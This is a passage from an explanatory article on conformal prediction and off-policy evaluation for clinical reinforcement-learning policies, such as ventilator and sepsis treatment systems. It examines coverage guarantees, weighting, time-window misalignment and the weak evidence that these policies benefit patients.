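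The disagreement score might be more useful as a warning. Among ten survivors and ten patients who died, it stayed low in the survivors and rose over time in those who died. Twenty patients are too few to establish that pattern. A filter based on the score would also tend to withhold advice from patients who are deteriorating.

### The outcome of a single decision

Bounding a patient's future outcome requires calibration cases with known outcomes under the treatment in question. Clinicians don't choose treatments at random, so the patients who received a treatment usually differ from those who would receive it under a new policy. Weighted conformal prediction corrects for this difference by counting some calibration patients more than others.

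Suppose a policy would give small breaths to everyone, and the records contain 100 stable and 100 unstable patients. Clinicians gave small breaths to 80 of the stable patients and 20 of the unstable ones. A model that predicts patients' blood oxygen on small breaths is wrong by more than 20 mmHg for 4 of the 80 stable patients and 8 of the 20 unstable ones. An interval of ±20 mmHg therefore misses 12 times in 100 and seems to have 88% coverage.

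But under the new policy, half the patients on small breaths would be unstable. The method therefore weights each patient by 1 divided by the probability of the treatment they got, which is 1.25 for stable patients and 5 for unstable ones. The weighted share of misses is (4 × 1.25 + 8 × 5)/200, or 22.5%. An interval of ±20 mmHg would therefore have only about 78% coverage under the policy, so a 90% interval has to be wider.

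With weights $w_i$ and scores $s_i$, the threshold is the smallest $q$ for which

$$\frac{\sum_{i:\,s_i \le q} w_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j + w_{\text{new}}} \;\ge\; 1-\alpha$$

The new patient's weight, $w_{\text{new}}$, appears only in the denominator. If this weight is too large, no finite threshold satisfies the condition and the interval contains every possible value. In the example, this happens at α = 0.1 if clinicians gave small breaths to fewer than about 4.5% of patients like the new one. A doctor can't use an infinite interval to choose a treatment, but can infer from it that the records contain too little evidence.

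Lei and Candès applied this method to medical treatment in *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects* (2020). The intervals have guaranteed coverage in a completely randomised trial, because researchers know the treatment probabilities. With hospital records, researchers must estimate those probabilities, and coverage holds approximately if either the estimates or the outcome model is accurate.

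A doctor choosing between two settings would like an interval for the individual treatment effect, which is the difference between the patient's outcomes under the two settings. Nobody can observe this difference directly, because each patient gets only one setting. A simple solution is to combine a 95% interval for each outcome into a 90% interval for the difference. If blood oxygen would be between 60 and 90 mmHg with one setting and between 55 and 85 with the other, the difference lies between −25 and +35 mmHg. This interval is valid, but it includes zero, so the doctor can't use it to determine which setting is better.

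*A Systematic Review of Conformal Inference Procedures for Treatment Effect Estimation* (Memmesheimer, Heuveline and Hesser, 2025) found eleven papers with methods of this kind, most of them for a single treatment decision. *Prediction Intervals for Individual Treatment Effects in a Multiple Decision Point Framework* (Bose and Dempsey, 2025) presents a method that allows many decisions per person. Its coverage guarantee weakens as the data depart from exchangeability, and repeated measurements of the same person are usually not exchangeable.

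Bose and Dempsey designed their method for trials of health apps, in which software decides at random, hundreds of times per person, whether to send a prompt, so the researchers know every treatment probability. Treatments in intensive-care records weren't randomised this way. The method's interval is also for the effect of one decision, and doesn't cover the result of following a policy for three days.

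### The outcome of a whole policy

Zhang, Shi and Luo (2022), in *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction*, construct intervals for what happens to a patient whose treatment follows a new policy $\pi$ through several decisions. Their method looks for past patients whose treatment happened to resemble the policy's:

1. For each past patient and each decision, it draws a random action, with probabilities proportional to $\pi(a \mid h)/\pi_b(a \mid h)$. Here $h$ is the patient's history so far and $\pi_b$ is the behaviour policy. Dividing by the clinicians' probability keeps popular treatments from dominating the sample.
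2. It keeps only the patients whose clinicians took the drawn action at every decision. If the policy always picks one action, these are the patients who got exactly the policy's treatment throughout.
3. It weights the remaining patients by 1 divided by the probability of such a match given their condition at the start, because matches are more common for some kinds of patients.
4. It uses their outcomes for weighted conformal prediction.

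Coverage is exact if the researchers know the behaviour policy. If they estimate it, the guarantee holds only in the limit of unlimited data, and only if the estimates converge to the true policy. Zhang and colleagues also tested the method on a video app's randomised experiment with known action probabilities. Four versions had coverage between 89.6% and 91.0%, against a target of 90%. This is good evidence that the method works for a single decision when the probabilities are known.

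However, few patients' treatment matches the policy throughout when there are many decisions. If clinicians have an 80% chance of matching a ventilator policy at each of 18 steps, and the matches are independent, the chance of a complete match is $0.8^{18}$, or 1.8%. Of the 2,927 patients in ConformalDQN's calibration set, about 53 would remain. The table shows how this number changes with the match rate and the length of the stay.

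| Match rate per step | Patients left after 8 steps | Patients left after 18 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,260 | 439 |
| 80% | 491 | 53 |
| 70% | 169 | 5 |
| 50% | 11 | 0.01 |

The average patient has about eight windows, so the middle column is closer to a typical case. But a policy that chooses among 343 actions could easily match clinicians less than half the time. Even 53 patients is a small calibration set, and unequal weights make its coverage vary more. Zhang and colleagues call this loss of cases the "curse of horizon", and their simulations stop at five decisions.

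Foffano, Russo and Proutiere (2023), in *Conformal Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes*, keep all the past cases and weight them instead. The weight of a case that starts in state $x$ and earns a total reward $y$ over $H$ steps is

$$w(x,y) = \mathbb{E}\left[\prod_{t=1}^{H}\frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}\;\middle|\; x, y\right]$$

Weighting doesn't solve the shortage of matches. If the policy picks exactly one action at each step, a single mismatch makes the product zero. With an 80% match rate at each of 18 steps, the product is zero for 98.2% of patients and about 56 for the others. Foffano and colleagues report that a neural network trained on such products tends to learn to output zero.

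They also prove that errors in the weights lower the guaranteed coverage from $1-\alpha$ to $1-\alpha-\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is half the average absolute error of the weights. The weights themselves average 1, so if they are 20% too high for some patients and 20% too low for the rest, a 90% guarantee becomes 80%. An error of 1% per step can grow to almost 20% over 18 steps.

In a simulated inventory problem with 20 and 40 decisions, the conformal intervals had better coverage than a standard reweighting method without conformal calibration. But both policies in that test were randomised versions of the same rule, and the researchers knew exactly how likely each policy was to choose each action. A ventilator policy would differ more from what clinicians do, and nobody knows exactly how likely they are to choose each treatment.

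A patient can only survive or die, so a 90% prediction set for a patient with a 75% chance of surviving will usually have to contain both outcomes. An interval for a measurement such as blood oxygen would be more informative, though less directly related to what matters to the patient.

### Using shorter stretches of treatment

Gan and colleagues reduce the number of matches needed in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon*. They use recorded rewards for only $k$ steps and let a model fill in the rest:

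$$\tilde G = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} r_{t+k-1} + \gamma^{k}\,\hat G(s_{t+k})$$

The last term is a random draw from the model's predicted distribution of future reward under the new policy. The weights now cover only $k$ decisions. With $k = 3$ and an 80% match rate, 51% of the stretches match the policy completely, against 1.8% of the 18-step records. The method samples stretches at random according to their weights, which also reduces the chance that neighbouring windows from one patient dominate the calibration.

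The price is that the model helps to produce the values used to check it. In the limit of unlimited calibration data, coverage is at least

$$1-\alpha-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,|\hat w - w| - \sqrt{2L\,\gamma^{k}\,W}$$

where the average runs over all starting times. $L$ is an upper limit on the probability density of the true total reward, and $W$ measures how far the model's predicted distribution is from the true one in the worst state. Suppose that the weights are perfect, $L = 1$, $W = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.75$. A 90% target then guarantees 63% coverage with $k = 1$, 69% with $k = 3$ and 75% with $k = 5$. Actual coverage may be much higher, but a longer stretch improves the guarantee only as long as the weights stay accurate, and that gets harder with each added step.

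The method fits a ventilator policy poorly if survival is the only reward. That reward comes at the end of the record, so most three-window stretches contain only zero rewards. The calibration would then mainly compare the model's predictions with its own later predictions. Smaller rewards for changes in the severity score would add some real observations, but the interval would still depend on the model's predictions of survival.

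Gan and colleagues tested the method on two small artificial problems and on Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which an algorithm drives a car up a hill. Coverage was close to 90%, while intervals taken directly from the learned reward distribution were too narrow in the two artificial problems. The new policies differed only moderately from the old ones, and no test used patient records. The proof requires the behaviour policy to give every action some minimum probability in every state. Ventilator records don't meet this condition, since clinicians never used some combinations.

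### Reasons that nobody recorded

All of these weights assume that the records contain every factor that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. But intensive-care doctors also respond to things that a database may lack, such as how hard a patient is working to breathe. Jin, Ren and Candès (2021), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Individual Treatment Effects*, give the example of a drug that doctors reserve for patients in critical condition. If the records don't show who was in critical condition, survival times among the drug's recipients will understate how long the whole population would survive on it.

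The same problem can break a coverage guarantee. Suppose a group of patients have the same values for the 44 variables ConformalDQN uses, but half have stiff lungs, which those variables don't include. Clinicians give high PEEP to 80% of the patients with stiff lungs and 20% of the others. A model learns the effects of high PEEP mostly from patients with stiff lungs, so its interval contains the true outcome for 95% of those patients but only 75% of the others.

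In the records, 80% of the patients on high PEEP have stiff lungs, so coverage appears to be 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 75%, or 91%. If a policy gave high PEEP to the whole group, coverage would be 85%. Weighting can't correct this, because the recorded probability of high PEEP is 50% for everyone and every patient gets the same weight. More patients with the same variables wouldn't help either.

Jin and colleagues partly solve this problem by assuming that the missing factor multiplies or divides the odds of treatment by at most Γ. They then widen the interval until it holds for every set of weights within that limit. In the PEEP example, the recorded odds are 1 to 1, but the true odds are 4 to 1 for patients with stiff lungs and 1 to 4 for the others, so Γ is 4. Instead of giving every patient a weight of 2, the method allows any weight from 1.25 to 5.

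Γ can't be estimated from the records, so someone has to choose it by judgement. Using data from an educational programme, Jin and colleagues calculated how large Γ would have to be to explain away each student's apparent benefit. It had to be above 2 for only 7% of the students. Their method also covers only a single decision. If the same kind of limit applied at each of 18 steps, with an 80% match rate and a Γ of just 1.2, a patient's true weight could be anywhere from about half to twice the estimate.

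An interval for a policy's outcome is therefore useful to a doctor only if the weights are accurate and the records contain the important reasons for treatment. The intervals then contain the patient's actual outcome at the stated rate, averaged over patients. Both conditions are hard to defend for a long stay in intensive care.

### Setting a limit on unsafe decisions

Conformal calibration can also set a limit on predicted risk, so that a system avoids decisions that exceed it. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2025) present such a method, HACO, in *Hybrid Adaptive Conformal Offline Reinforcement Learning for Fair Population Health Management*. They used records from Waymark, a company that coordinates care for people on Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people with low incomes. The data cover 2.77 million decisions about 168,126 patients, such as whether to phone, text or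 visit them.

HACO first estimates the probability that a patient will soon have an emergency visit or an unplanned hospital stay. It then sets a threshold at the $(1-\alpha)$ quantile of the predicted risks in a calibration set. With α = 0.1, the threshold was 3.8%, and about 90% of the predictions were below it. HACO masks the steps with predicted risks above the threshold as unsafe and trains a policy on the others.

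α therefore sets the share of steps that HACO masks. It doesn't set the share that lead to harm, and the threshold doesn't depend on whether any calibration patient came to harm. If the risk model produced random numbers, the same procedure would still mask about 10% of steps, and the harm rate among the others would not fall.

The actual risk model was much better than random. The harm rate was 1.82% across all steps and 1.15% among the 87.9% that HACO kept. These figures imply a rate of about 6.7% among the masked steps, almost six times the rate among the kept steps. Basu and colleagues describe the difference between 1.82% and 1.15% as a 37% relative reduction in harm.

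But HACO didn't prevent any of that harm. It calculates risk from the patient's state alone, so safe and dangerous actions for the same patient get the same risk score. When that score is above the threshold, HACO masks the whole step. The harm rate falls because the calculation leaves out the patients in most danger, who still need care. A similar rule for ventilators would remove the sickest patients from the statistics without making anyone's settings safer.

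Lowering α loosens the filter, as it does in ConformalDQN. Reducing α from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the threshold from the 90th to the 99th percentile, so the filter masks fewer steps, although Basu and colleagues write that a smaller α is stricter.

The policy itself seems to have learned little. A comparison model that imitated the care coordinators predicted their action correctly 11.1% of the time, the same rate as random guessing among nine actions. HACO's estimated value was similar to that model's.

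To control harm directly, designers would have to choose the threshold using observed harm. They could raise it only while the harm rate among the calibration steps they kept, corrected for sample size, stayed below a target such as 1%. The resulting limit would still apply only to harm under the coordinators' past actions. Limiting harm under a new policy requires weights like those for outcome intervals, or another way to account for the change in behaviour, as methods such as Conformal Policy Control aim to do.

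### The targets compared

| Target and example | What the rate covers | Main assumptions | What a user may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician's action (ConformalDQN) | How often the permitted set contains the clinician's choice | New windows are exchangeable with calibration windows | The filter rarely excludes what clinicians would do |
| Selected recommendations (SAFER) | The expected share of shown recommendations on which two networks disagree beyond a cutoff | Patients are independent draws from one population | The networks mostly agree about the recommendations shown, and may both be wrong |
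| Outcome under a new policy (conformal off-policy prediction) | How often the interval contains the patient's outcome under that policy | Accurate treatment probabilities, enough matching cases, and no missing reasons for treatment | The outcome will probably lie in the interval, which may be very wide |
| Unsafe decisions (HACO) | The share of steps with predicted risk below a threshold | New steps are exchangeable with calibration steps | The system masks roughly a chosen share of steps, with no limit on the harm rate |

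## Is there evidence that these policies would help patients?

A well-calibrated interval doesn't show whether patients would do better under a policy than under their clinicians. Researchers have rarely tested this directly by treating some patients on the policy's advice and comparing them with others. In *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) reviewed 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in healthcare from the past decade. Only three had tested their policies on people in a prospective trial, while two had used simulated patients and 45 had relied entirely on old records. Most claims of benefit therefore depend on off-policy evaluation, usually by FQE or by reweighting past patients.

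### FQE can repeat the policy's mistakes

Researchers often fit FQE to the same records that trained the policy. In the earlier example, Q-learning overrated very large breaths because all four patients who got them happened to survive. When FQE fits a new network to those records, it learns from the same four survivors and produces about the same inflated value.

Testing on new patients would remove this kind of luck, but evaluations on a test set don't always use those patients' outcomes. *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced the T-CQL policy, fitted FQE to the training patients and then averaged its values over the test patients' starting states, so the test patients' outcomes had no effect on the score.

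New outcome data wouldn't remove every error either. If clinicians never used a setting, FQE's estimate of its value is a guess, however many patients the records contain. If doctors chose a setting for a reason the database omits, new records from the same hospital will omit it too.

FQE is still better than the policy's own Q-values. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, compared the two in about 450 training runs on stroke records, and the gains estimated from Q-values were 5 to 131 times as large as FQE's. Rhee also cites earlier work by Tang and Wiens in which FQE's ranking of policies correlated with the true ranking at 0.89, compared with less than 0.3 for Q-values. But a method can rank policies well and still overstate their advantage over clinicians.

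### Importance sampling runs short of patients

Importance sampling avoids some of these problems because it uses patients' actual outcomes. It gives patient $i$ a weight $w_i$, the same product of probability ratios that Foffano and colleagues use, and takes the weighted average of the outcomes. Patients count for more if their treatment resembled what the policy would have chosen.

The difficulty is that a few patients can end up with almost all the weight. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, measure this with the effective sample size:

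$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If 100 patients have equal weights, the effective sample size is 100. If one patient has a weight of 50 and the other 99 have weights of 0.5, the effective sample size is 3.9, so the estimate is about as reliable as an estimate from four patients.

Sun and Tang evaluate a mixture that follows the policy 90% of the time and imitates clinicians the other 10%, so that a single mismatch doesn't reduce a patient's weight to zero. Suppose clinicians have a 50% chance of choosing the policy's action at each step. A match then multiplies the patient's weight by (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5)/0.5, or 1.9, and a mismatch multiplies it by 0.1. After eight steps, a patient's weight is about 170 with no mismatches and about 9 with one.

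On average, the effective sample size in this example shrinks by a factor of 1.81 with each step. A test set of 5,854 patients, the size of ConformalDQN's, would have an effective size of about 51 patients after eight steps. After 18 steps, a single patient would dominate the estimate.

Sun and Tang also cap the weights at a level that works out to about 18 after eight steps. The cap makes the estimate steadier but partly undoes the correction for differences between the policy and the clinicians, so the estimate moves back towards what clinicians achieved.

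Rhee's stroke data show that the shortage can be severe even in a simple problem. Each patient had only two decision points with six drug options, yet the effective sample size was 0.21% of the actual one, below Rhee's 10% minimum for a usable estimate. If the same percentage applied to all 44,894 patients in the main analysis, the effective sample size would be about 94.

VentAI chooses among 343 possible actions, but its estimated return also came from a reweighting method. Peine and colleagues got almost the same result in a second database (84.1, against 83.3 in the first). The result is therefore less likely to be peculiar to one hospital, but any weakness in the method affects both numbers.

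Researchers often combine the approaches in a "doubly robust" estimate, which starts with a fitted value, as in FQE, and uses weighted outcomes to correct it. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) used one to score a policy in which a language model proposes doses and a value network picks among them. The policy's estimated value was 0.214 higher than the clinicians', with a 95% interval from 0.091 to 0.300, and the FQE estimate agreed. This agreement is some evidence against a fault in either calculation, but much weaker evidence that the policy would help patients, because the same missing information would bias both estimates.

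### What happened in 98 simulated patients

The T-CQL study used a physiological simulation to check FQE's results. Its policy was trained with a version of conservative Q-learning for pressure-controlled ventilation, in which staff set the pressure of each breath rather than its volume. The policy chooses PEEP, FiO2, breathing rate, the pressure during inhalation, and the ratio of inhalation time to exhalation time. Each setting is divided into levels, which gives 13,440 possible combinations.

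The training data came from the third and fourth editions of MIMIC. To avoid counting patients twice, the researchers used only patients from 2013 onwards in the fourth edition. They divided 994,080 hours of ventilation from 11,585 patients into two-hour windows and used 80% of the data for training. The full dataset has about 37 windows per combination on average, though clinicians' choices were surely concentrated on a small share of the combinations.

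The final reward was for 90-day survival, as in DeepVent. Half of each smaller reward along the way came from changes in the APACHE II severity score and half from changes in driving pressure. Unlike the rewards for DeepVent and ConformalDQN, this reward directly penalizes a rise in driving pressure, a known cause of lung injury.

T-CQL reads a patient's recent history with a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. It also varies the weight of the conservative penalty between patients:

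$$w(s) = w_0\, e^{\beta\, u(s)}$$

Here $w_0$ is the base weight, $u(s)$ is the estimated uncertainty, and $\beta$ controls how strongly uncertainty affects the penalty. With $\beta = 1$, an uncertainty of 2 makes the penalty 7.4 times as heavy. This is meant to keep the policy closer to clinicians' choices when the patient is unfamiliar, without making it overly cautious for everyone.

But $u(s)$ probably doesn't measure unfamiliarity. The network gives each window in the patient's history a score, and $u(s)$ is the variance of those scores. It could be low for a very unusual patient whose condition is stable and high for a common kind of patient who is deteriorating. The published training objective doesn't tie the scores to prediction errors either. Since the penalty is never negative, the network can reduce its total loss by making $u(s)$ smaller, unless the code prevents this.

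Another term in the objective penalizes changes in the Q-values when the most recent window is removed from the history. This makes the policy less sensitive to a faulty measurement but could also make it slower to react when a patient suddenly gets worse.

The researchers ran the simulation on a model of the heart and lungs that its developers have refined over many years. They generated 98 digital twins by drawing lung stiffness, airway resistance, blood gases and other starting values from ranges calibrated on patients at Aachen University Hospital. Each twin represents a plausible patient, not necessarily a real one. The policy chose settings, the simulation calculated the twin's response, and the policy then chose again.

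The safety limits had three parts. Oxygen pressure in the arterial blood had to be at least 60 mmHg, carbon dioxide pressure at most 60 mmHg, and peak airway pressure at most 35 cmH2O. The reported percentages match whole numbers of twins:

| Policy | FQE score | Met all safety limits | Number of twins (of 98) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 0.46 | 43.88% | 43 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | 0.63 | 41.83% | 41 |
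| DeepVent | 0.79 | 34.69% | 34 |
| T-CQL | 0.87 | 47.96% | 47 |
| Double Q-network | Excluded for overestimation | 22.45% | 22 |

DeepVent ranked far above the clinicians on FQE but below them in the simulation. Batch-constrained Q-learning also beat the clinicians on FQE but not in the simulation. Only T-CQL beat them on both.

FQE may have overestimated DeepVent's value, which is how the researchers interpret the discrepancy between FQE and the simulation. Or the two tests may disagree because they measure different things. FQE estimated a reward based largely on survival, while the simulation measured blood gases and pressure, and a patient can survive after several hours outside the limits for these. Either way, a hospital that relied on the FQE score would have expected the policy to be much safer than it was in the simulation.

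T-CQL's advantage over clinicians is only four twins. As with ConformalDQN, the published margin of error, here about one percentage point, leaves out the chance variation that comes from a limited number of cases. A rate near 45% from 98 independent cases has a standard error of about five points. DeepVent's shortfall of nine twins is larger, but it could also be partly chance. The fairness of the comparison with clinicians also depends on how the habits of Boston doctors were applied to simulated patients.

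T-CQL reduced driving pressure while meeting the gas targets in 44 twins, compared with 37 for the clinicians, which is encouraging for lung protection. But T-CQL failed to meet the limits in 51 of the 98 twins. Some of those twins may have been so ill that no settings would have worked. Searching for the best achievable settings in each twin would show how many.

Simulated patients are good for finding bad policies. If a policy's settings leave a realistic simulated patient short of oxygen, nobody should try them on a person. Simulation can reveal such harm even in states that the hospital records don't contain. T-CQL's test was also more independent than many, because the policy learned from hospital records rather than the simulator. A policy trained in a simulator can learn to exploit the simulator's errors, and testing it in the same simulator wouldn't reveal that.

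A good result in a simulator is harder to interpret because the simulator covers only gas exchange and circulation over a limited period. Patients also die of infections, kidney failure and complications of sedation, and lung injury can develop over days through inflammation. The simulator can't show whether T-CQL would reduce any of these deaths, and the policy may respond differently to real measurements that are late, missing or wrong.

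### Four-hour windows can reverse cause and effect

Intensive-care staff measure and treat patients at irregular times. Most researchers divide the record into equal windows, often four hours long, and summarise each one. Tang and colleagues found a common error in this step ("Off by a beat", *npj Digital Medicine*, 2026).

Suppose a nurse finds low blood pressure at 8:30, a doctor starts a vasopressor at 9:00, and the pressure stays normal until noon. The average pressure from 8:00 to 12:00 is then normal. If researchers treat this average as the patient's state before treatment and pair it with the treatment from the same window, the doctor seems to have given a vasopressor to a patient with normal blood pressure, because the average includes the drug's effect.

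The policy was trained on summaries that included the hours after each treatment decision. In use, it would have only the hours before. At noon, for example, it would have to choose the afternoon's treatment from a summary of the morning. If the test data have the same misalignment, the policy's scores look good despite the error.

Tang's team found this mistake in about 80% of the papers it examined on reinforcement learning for sepsis, including its own earlier work, according to Emory University, where Tang works. In simulations based on clinical data, misaligned policies recommended too much or too little treatment in nearly half of patient states and did not change mortality. Correctly aligned policies reduced simulated mortality by 8–10%.

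The 80% figure applies to sepsis papers, but VentAI and ConformalDQN also use four-hour windows, so their alignment needs the same check. Tang and colleagues' solution is to pair the summary of each window with the treatment given in the next.

Frost and colleagues show that this correction leaves a different problem when windows are long. In the blood pressure example, the vasopressor from the 8:00–12:00 window is now paired with the patient's condition from 4:00 to 8:00, before the pressure fell. The algorithm treats the low reading at 8:30 as a result of the drug, so in the data it looks as if a doctor gave a vasopressor for no reason and the patient's blood pressure then dropped.

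They measured how often this happens in 12,238 MIMIC-IV patients on insulin infusions by looking for high or low blood sugar readings followed by a matching change in insulin. In more than 70% of these pairs, the reading and the response fell in the same window, so the windows reversed their order. This is expected given how quickly staff respond. The median delay after a high reading was 14 minutes, and a 14-minute gap that starts at a random time has a 77% chance of falling within a single one-hour window and a 94% chance of falling within a single four-hour window.

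Frost and colleagues then ran a simulated trial so they could compare FQE's predictions with the policies' actual results. They used 30 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes from a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal studies. A program acting as a competent but imperfect clinician adjusted insulin at irregular intervals of 10 minutes to two hours. The researchers trained policies on the resulting records, either with the original timing or after resampling, and then tested each policy on virtual patients that were not in its training data.

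When trained on data with the original timing, conservative Q-learning and implicit Q-learning clearly outperformed the simulated clinician. Every policy trained on four-hour windows did worse than the clinician, and the worst scored up to 60% below policies trained on the original data. Yet for policies trained on two-hour and four-hour windows, fitted Q evaluation (FQE) predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times as good as the actual ones. A team with only the binned records would have had good reason to start a clinical trial of a harmful policy by the usual standards.

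FQE's predictions were fairly accurate on data with the original timing, which is good evidence that the method can work. But the researchers generated 10 million time steps for training, and the simulated clinician based its choices only on the recorded variables, so hospital records are a much harder case. Frost and colleagues also caution that their virtual patients have few measurements and randomly timed decisions, which may make averaging more harmful than it would be for real patients.

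Sun and Tang studied the length of the window with real sepsis records. Of the 13 earlier sepsis studies they list, 11 used four-hour windows, most of them following the AI Clinician. Sun and Tang trained batch-constrained policies with windows of one, two, four and eight hours on the same patients, with the corrected alignment. One-hour and two-hour windows gave the best and most stable results overall, but only when a fixed model of clinicians' behaviour guided the training, and the ranking changed with a different training setup.

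Researchers had to score these policies by importance sampling, which gets harder as time steps get shorter. An 80-hour record contains 20 four-hour decisions or 80 one-hour decisions, and each decision adds another factor to the weights. Shorter steps preserve more of the true order of events but leave fewer patients whose treatment matches the policy. Four-hour steps still seem too long for ventilator settings, since staff may change the oxygen within minutes of an alarm.

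### Easier patients can look like better treatment

A policy can also seem beneficial because the patients whose records support it were less ill. Rhee found signs of this in a Korean stroke registry. The policies chose among combinations of clot-preventing and cholesterol-lowering drugs. The reward depended mainly on disability after three months, scored from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death).

The main policy's advantage over physicians, as estimated by FQE, was 0.0069, which was just statistically significant. When Rhee added a penalty for early deterioration to the reward, the advantage rose to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). A standard sensitivity check suggested that only a very strong hidden factor could account for this.

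Rhee then trained a model to predict each patient's disability score from information available before treatment, and based the reward only on the difference between the predicted and actual scores. Suppose the model predicted a score of 1 for a mildly affected patient who ended at 2, and a score of 5 for a severely affected patient who ended at 4. Without the adjustment, their rewards are about −0.33 and −0.67, so the mild case gets the higher reward. With the adjustment, the rewards are about −0.17 and +0.17, so the severe case does, because that patient did better than predicted.

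After Rhee adjusted both the disability reward and the deterioration penalty, the advantage fell from 0.0101 to 0.0025 and was no longer significant. When disability was measured after one year, the advantage fell from 0.0133 to −0.0004. A separate analysis found no significant difference in repeat strokes between treatments.

Subtracting a number that is fixed before treatment should change the value of every policy by the same amount, so a perfect evaluation would give the same advantage with or without it. The original estimate must therefore have counted some differences between patients as benefits of the policy, either because the patient state left them out or because the network failed to account for them. Part of the drop may instead be due to the adjusted reward also omitting a bonus for good recovery and an extra penalty for death.

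The adjustment could also remove some real benefit, but Rhee estimates that it removes at most 27%, too little to change the conclusion. Even the unadjusted advantage of 0.0101 equals only 0.06 points on the disability scale.

The stroke result doesn't transfer directly to ventilators. Most of the stroke patients already received the drugs that guidelines recommend, which left little room for improvement, and their recorded state hardly changed between the two decisions, whereas ventilated patients change constantly. But 90-day survival also depends heavily on how ill a patient was at the start, and ConformalDQN's estimated survival rate comes from a reward that doesn't adjust for initial severity.

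VentPilot, a ventilator system described in the *Journal of Intensive Care* in October 2026, combines offline reinforcement learning with the preferences of intensive-care doctors. The study covered 4,296 adults: 3,002 for development, 283 for a test at Seoul National University Hospital, and 1,011 for a test at the Mayo Clinic in the United States.

The main result concerns ventilator-free days, the days a patient is alive and breathing without the machine, usually out of 28. According to Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026), patients whose care more closely resembled VentPilot's advice had 5.0 more such days in Seoul and 3.1 more at Mayo. Azra Bihorac, whose research group works on such methods, wrote the article.

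No patient was assigned to care guided by VentPilot, so the difference may reflect which patients received care similar to its recommendations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital has 100 patients with mild lung failure, who average 22 ventilator-free days, and 100 with severe failure, who average 12, and that ventilator settings make no difference to either group. Doctors' choices resemble the policy's for 80 of the mild cases and 30 of the severe ones, because mild cases are easier to manage by the usual rules. The patients with similar care then average 19.3 days and the others 14.2, a gap of about five days that the policy did not cause.

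The VentPilot researchers weighted their patients to correct for differences like this, but weighting can't correct for differences that nobody recorded. Finding an advantage at two hospitals in different countries makes a fluke less likely, but doctors in both places probably find the same kinds of patients easy to treat.

FQE also gave VentPilot a higher estimated value than the clinicians, but this separate estimate is on the scale of the system's reward, so it doesn't confirm the 5.0 or 3.1 days. The researchers acknowledge the limits of retrospective data and call for further clinical evaluation. Their result is among the more promising ventilator results based on records, because it uses an outcome that matters to patients and includes an outside hospital.

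### Doctors' ratings and patient trials

Expert opinion is another form of evidence. Tao, Qin and colleagues (2026) presented *Delphi*, a sepsis system that combines learned Q-values with rules from clinical guidelines and from clinicians' past behaviour. A language model then writes a justification for each recommendation. In a blinded evaluation, physicians rated Delphi's recommendations higher than the treatments patients had actually received, by 10.4% for safety, 8.9% for understandability and 5.75% for willingness to adopt the advice.

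Blinding matters because doctors may judge a treatment differently if they know a computer chose it. The ratings suggest that experts find Delphi's advice at least plausible, which FQE can't establish. But experts can be wrong about what helps, as when many doctors considered large breaths normal before the ARDS Network trial. A persuasive explanation can also improve a rating without improving the treatment. Pei and colleagues warn that people can mistake a justification for evidence of benefit, and their system writes its explanation only after it has chosen the dose.

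Trials are scarcer in intensive care than in medicine as a whole. At least one of the three prospective trials that Frost and colleagues found concerned insulin for diabetes. A 2024 systematic review by Otten and colleagues, cited in the T-CQL paper, found that all the reinforcement learning systems for critically ill patients had been evaluated only on past records. In the published tests of VentAI, DeepVent, ConformalDQN, T-CQL, VentPilot, SAFER and HACO, no patient received treatment on the system's advice, so the conformal systems have no more evidence from use in patients than the others.

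Randomised trials of automated breathing support are possible. In August 2026, researchers reported a trial with 300 hospital patients in which a device that adjusted oxygen kept patients' oxygen levels in the target range 85% of the time, compared with 63% when staff adjusted it (HealthDay, *AI-Managed Oxygen Promotes More Stable Oxygen Levels In Patients*, 2026). A trial of a learned ventilator policy would need to be larger, because deaths are a less sensitive measure than time in range. If ConformalDQN's estimated survival gain of nine percentage points were real, a trial with about 630 patients would have an 80% chance of detecting it. The same chance of detecting a three-point gain would require more than 6,000 patients.

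## When does the coverage guarantee fail in intensive care?

No trial has tested the conformal systems on patients, so a hospital considering one might rely heavily on its stated error rate. That rate assumes that new cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases. Intensive-care data often break this assumption, because each patient supplies many windows of data and because patients, hospitals and clinical habits change. Even when the assumption holds, the rate is an average, and the error rate for a particular group of patients can be much higher.

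### Many windows from fewer patients

ConformalDQN's threshold comes from 23,605 four-hour windows, but these belong to only 2,927 patients, about eight windows each. Neighbouring windows tend to be alike, so if the imitation network wrongly predicts what clinicians do for a patient at noon, its prediction for four o'clock will probably be wrong too.

The threshold is therefore less precise than the number of windows suggests. Noonan (2026), in *The Exceedance Design Effect*, derives an effective sample size for a threshold set on $n$ cases that come in clusters, such as the windows of one patient:

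$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(\tilde m - 1)\,\rho}, \qquad \tilde m = \frac{\sum_j m_j^2}{\sum_j m_j}$$

Here $m_j$ is the number of windows from patient $j$, so $\tilde m$ is an average that gives more weight to long stays. The correlation $\rho$ measures whether two windows from one patient tend to fall on the same side of the threshold. It can differ from the correlation between the scores. In one of Noonan's examples, the scores have zero correlation, but the variance of coverage is 44% higher than with independent cases.

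Correlation within clusters can greatly reduce the effective sample size. In an example from *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), 600 segments of brain recordings in clusters of 20, with a correlation of 0.6 within clusters, are equivalent to about 48 independent segments.

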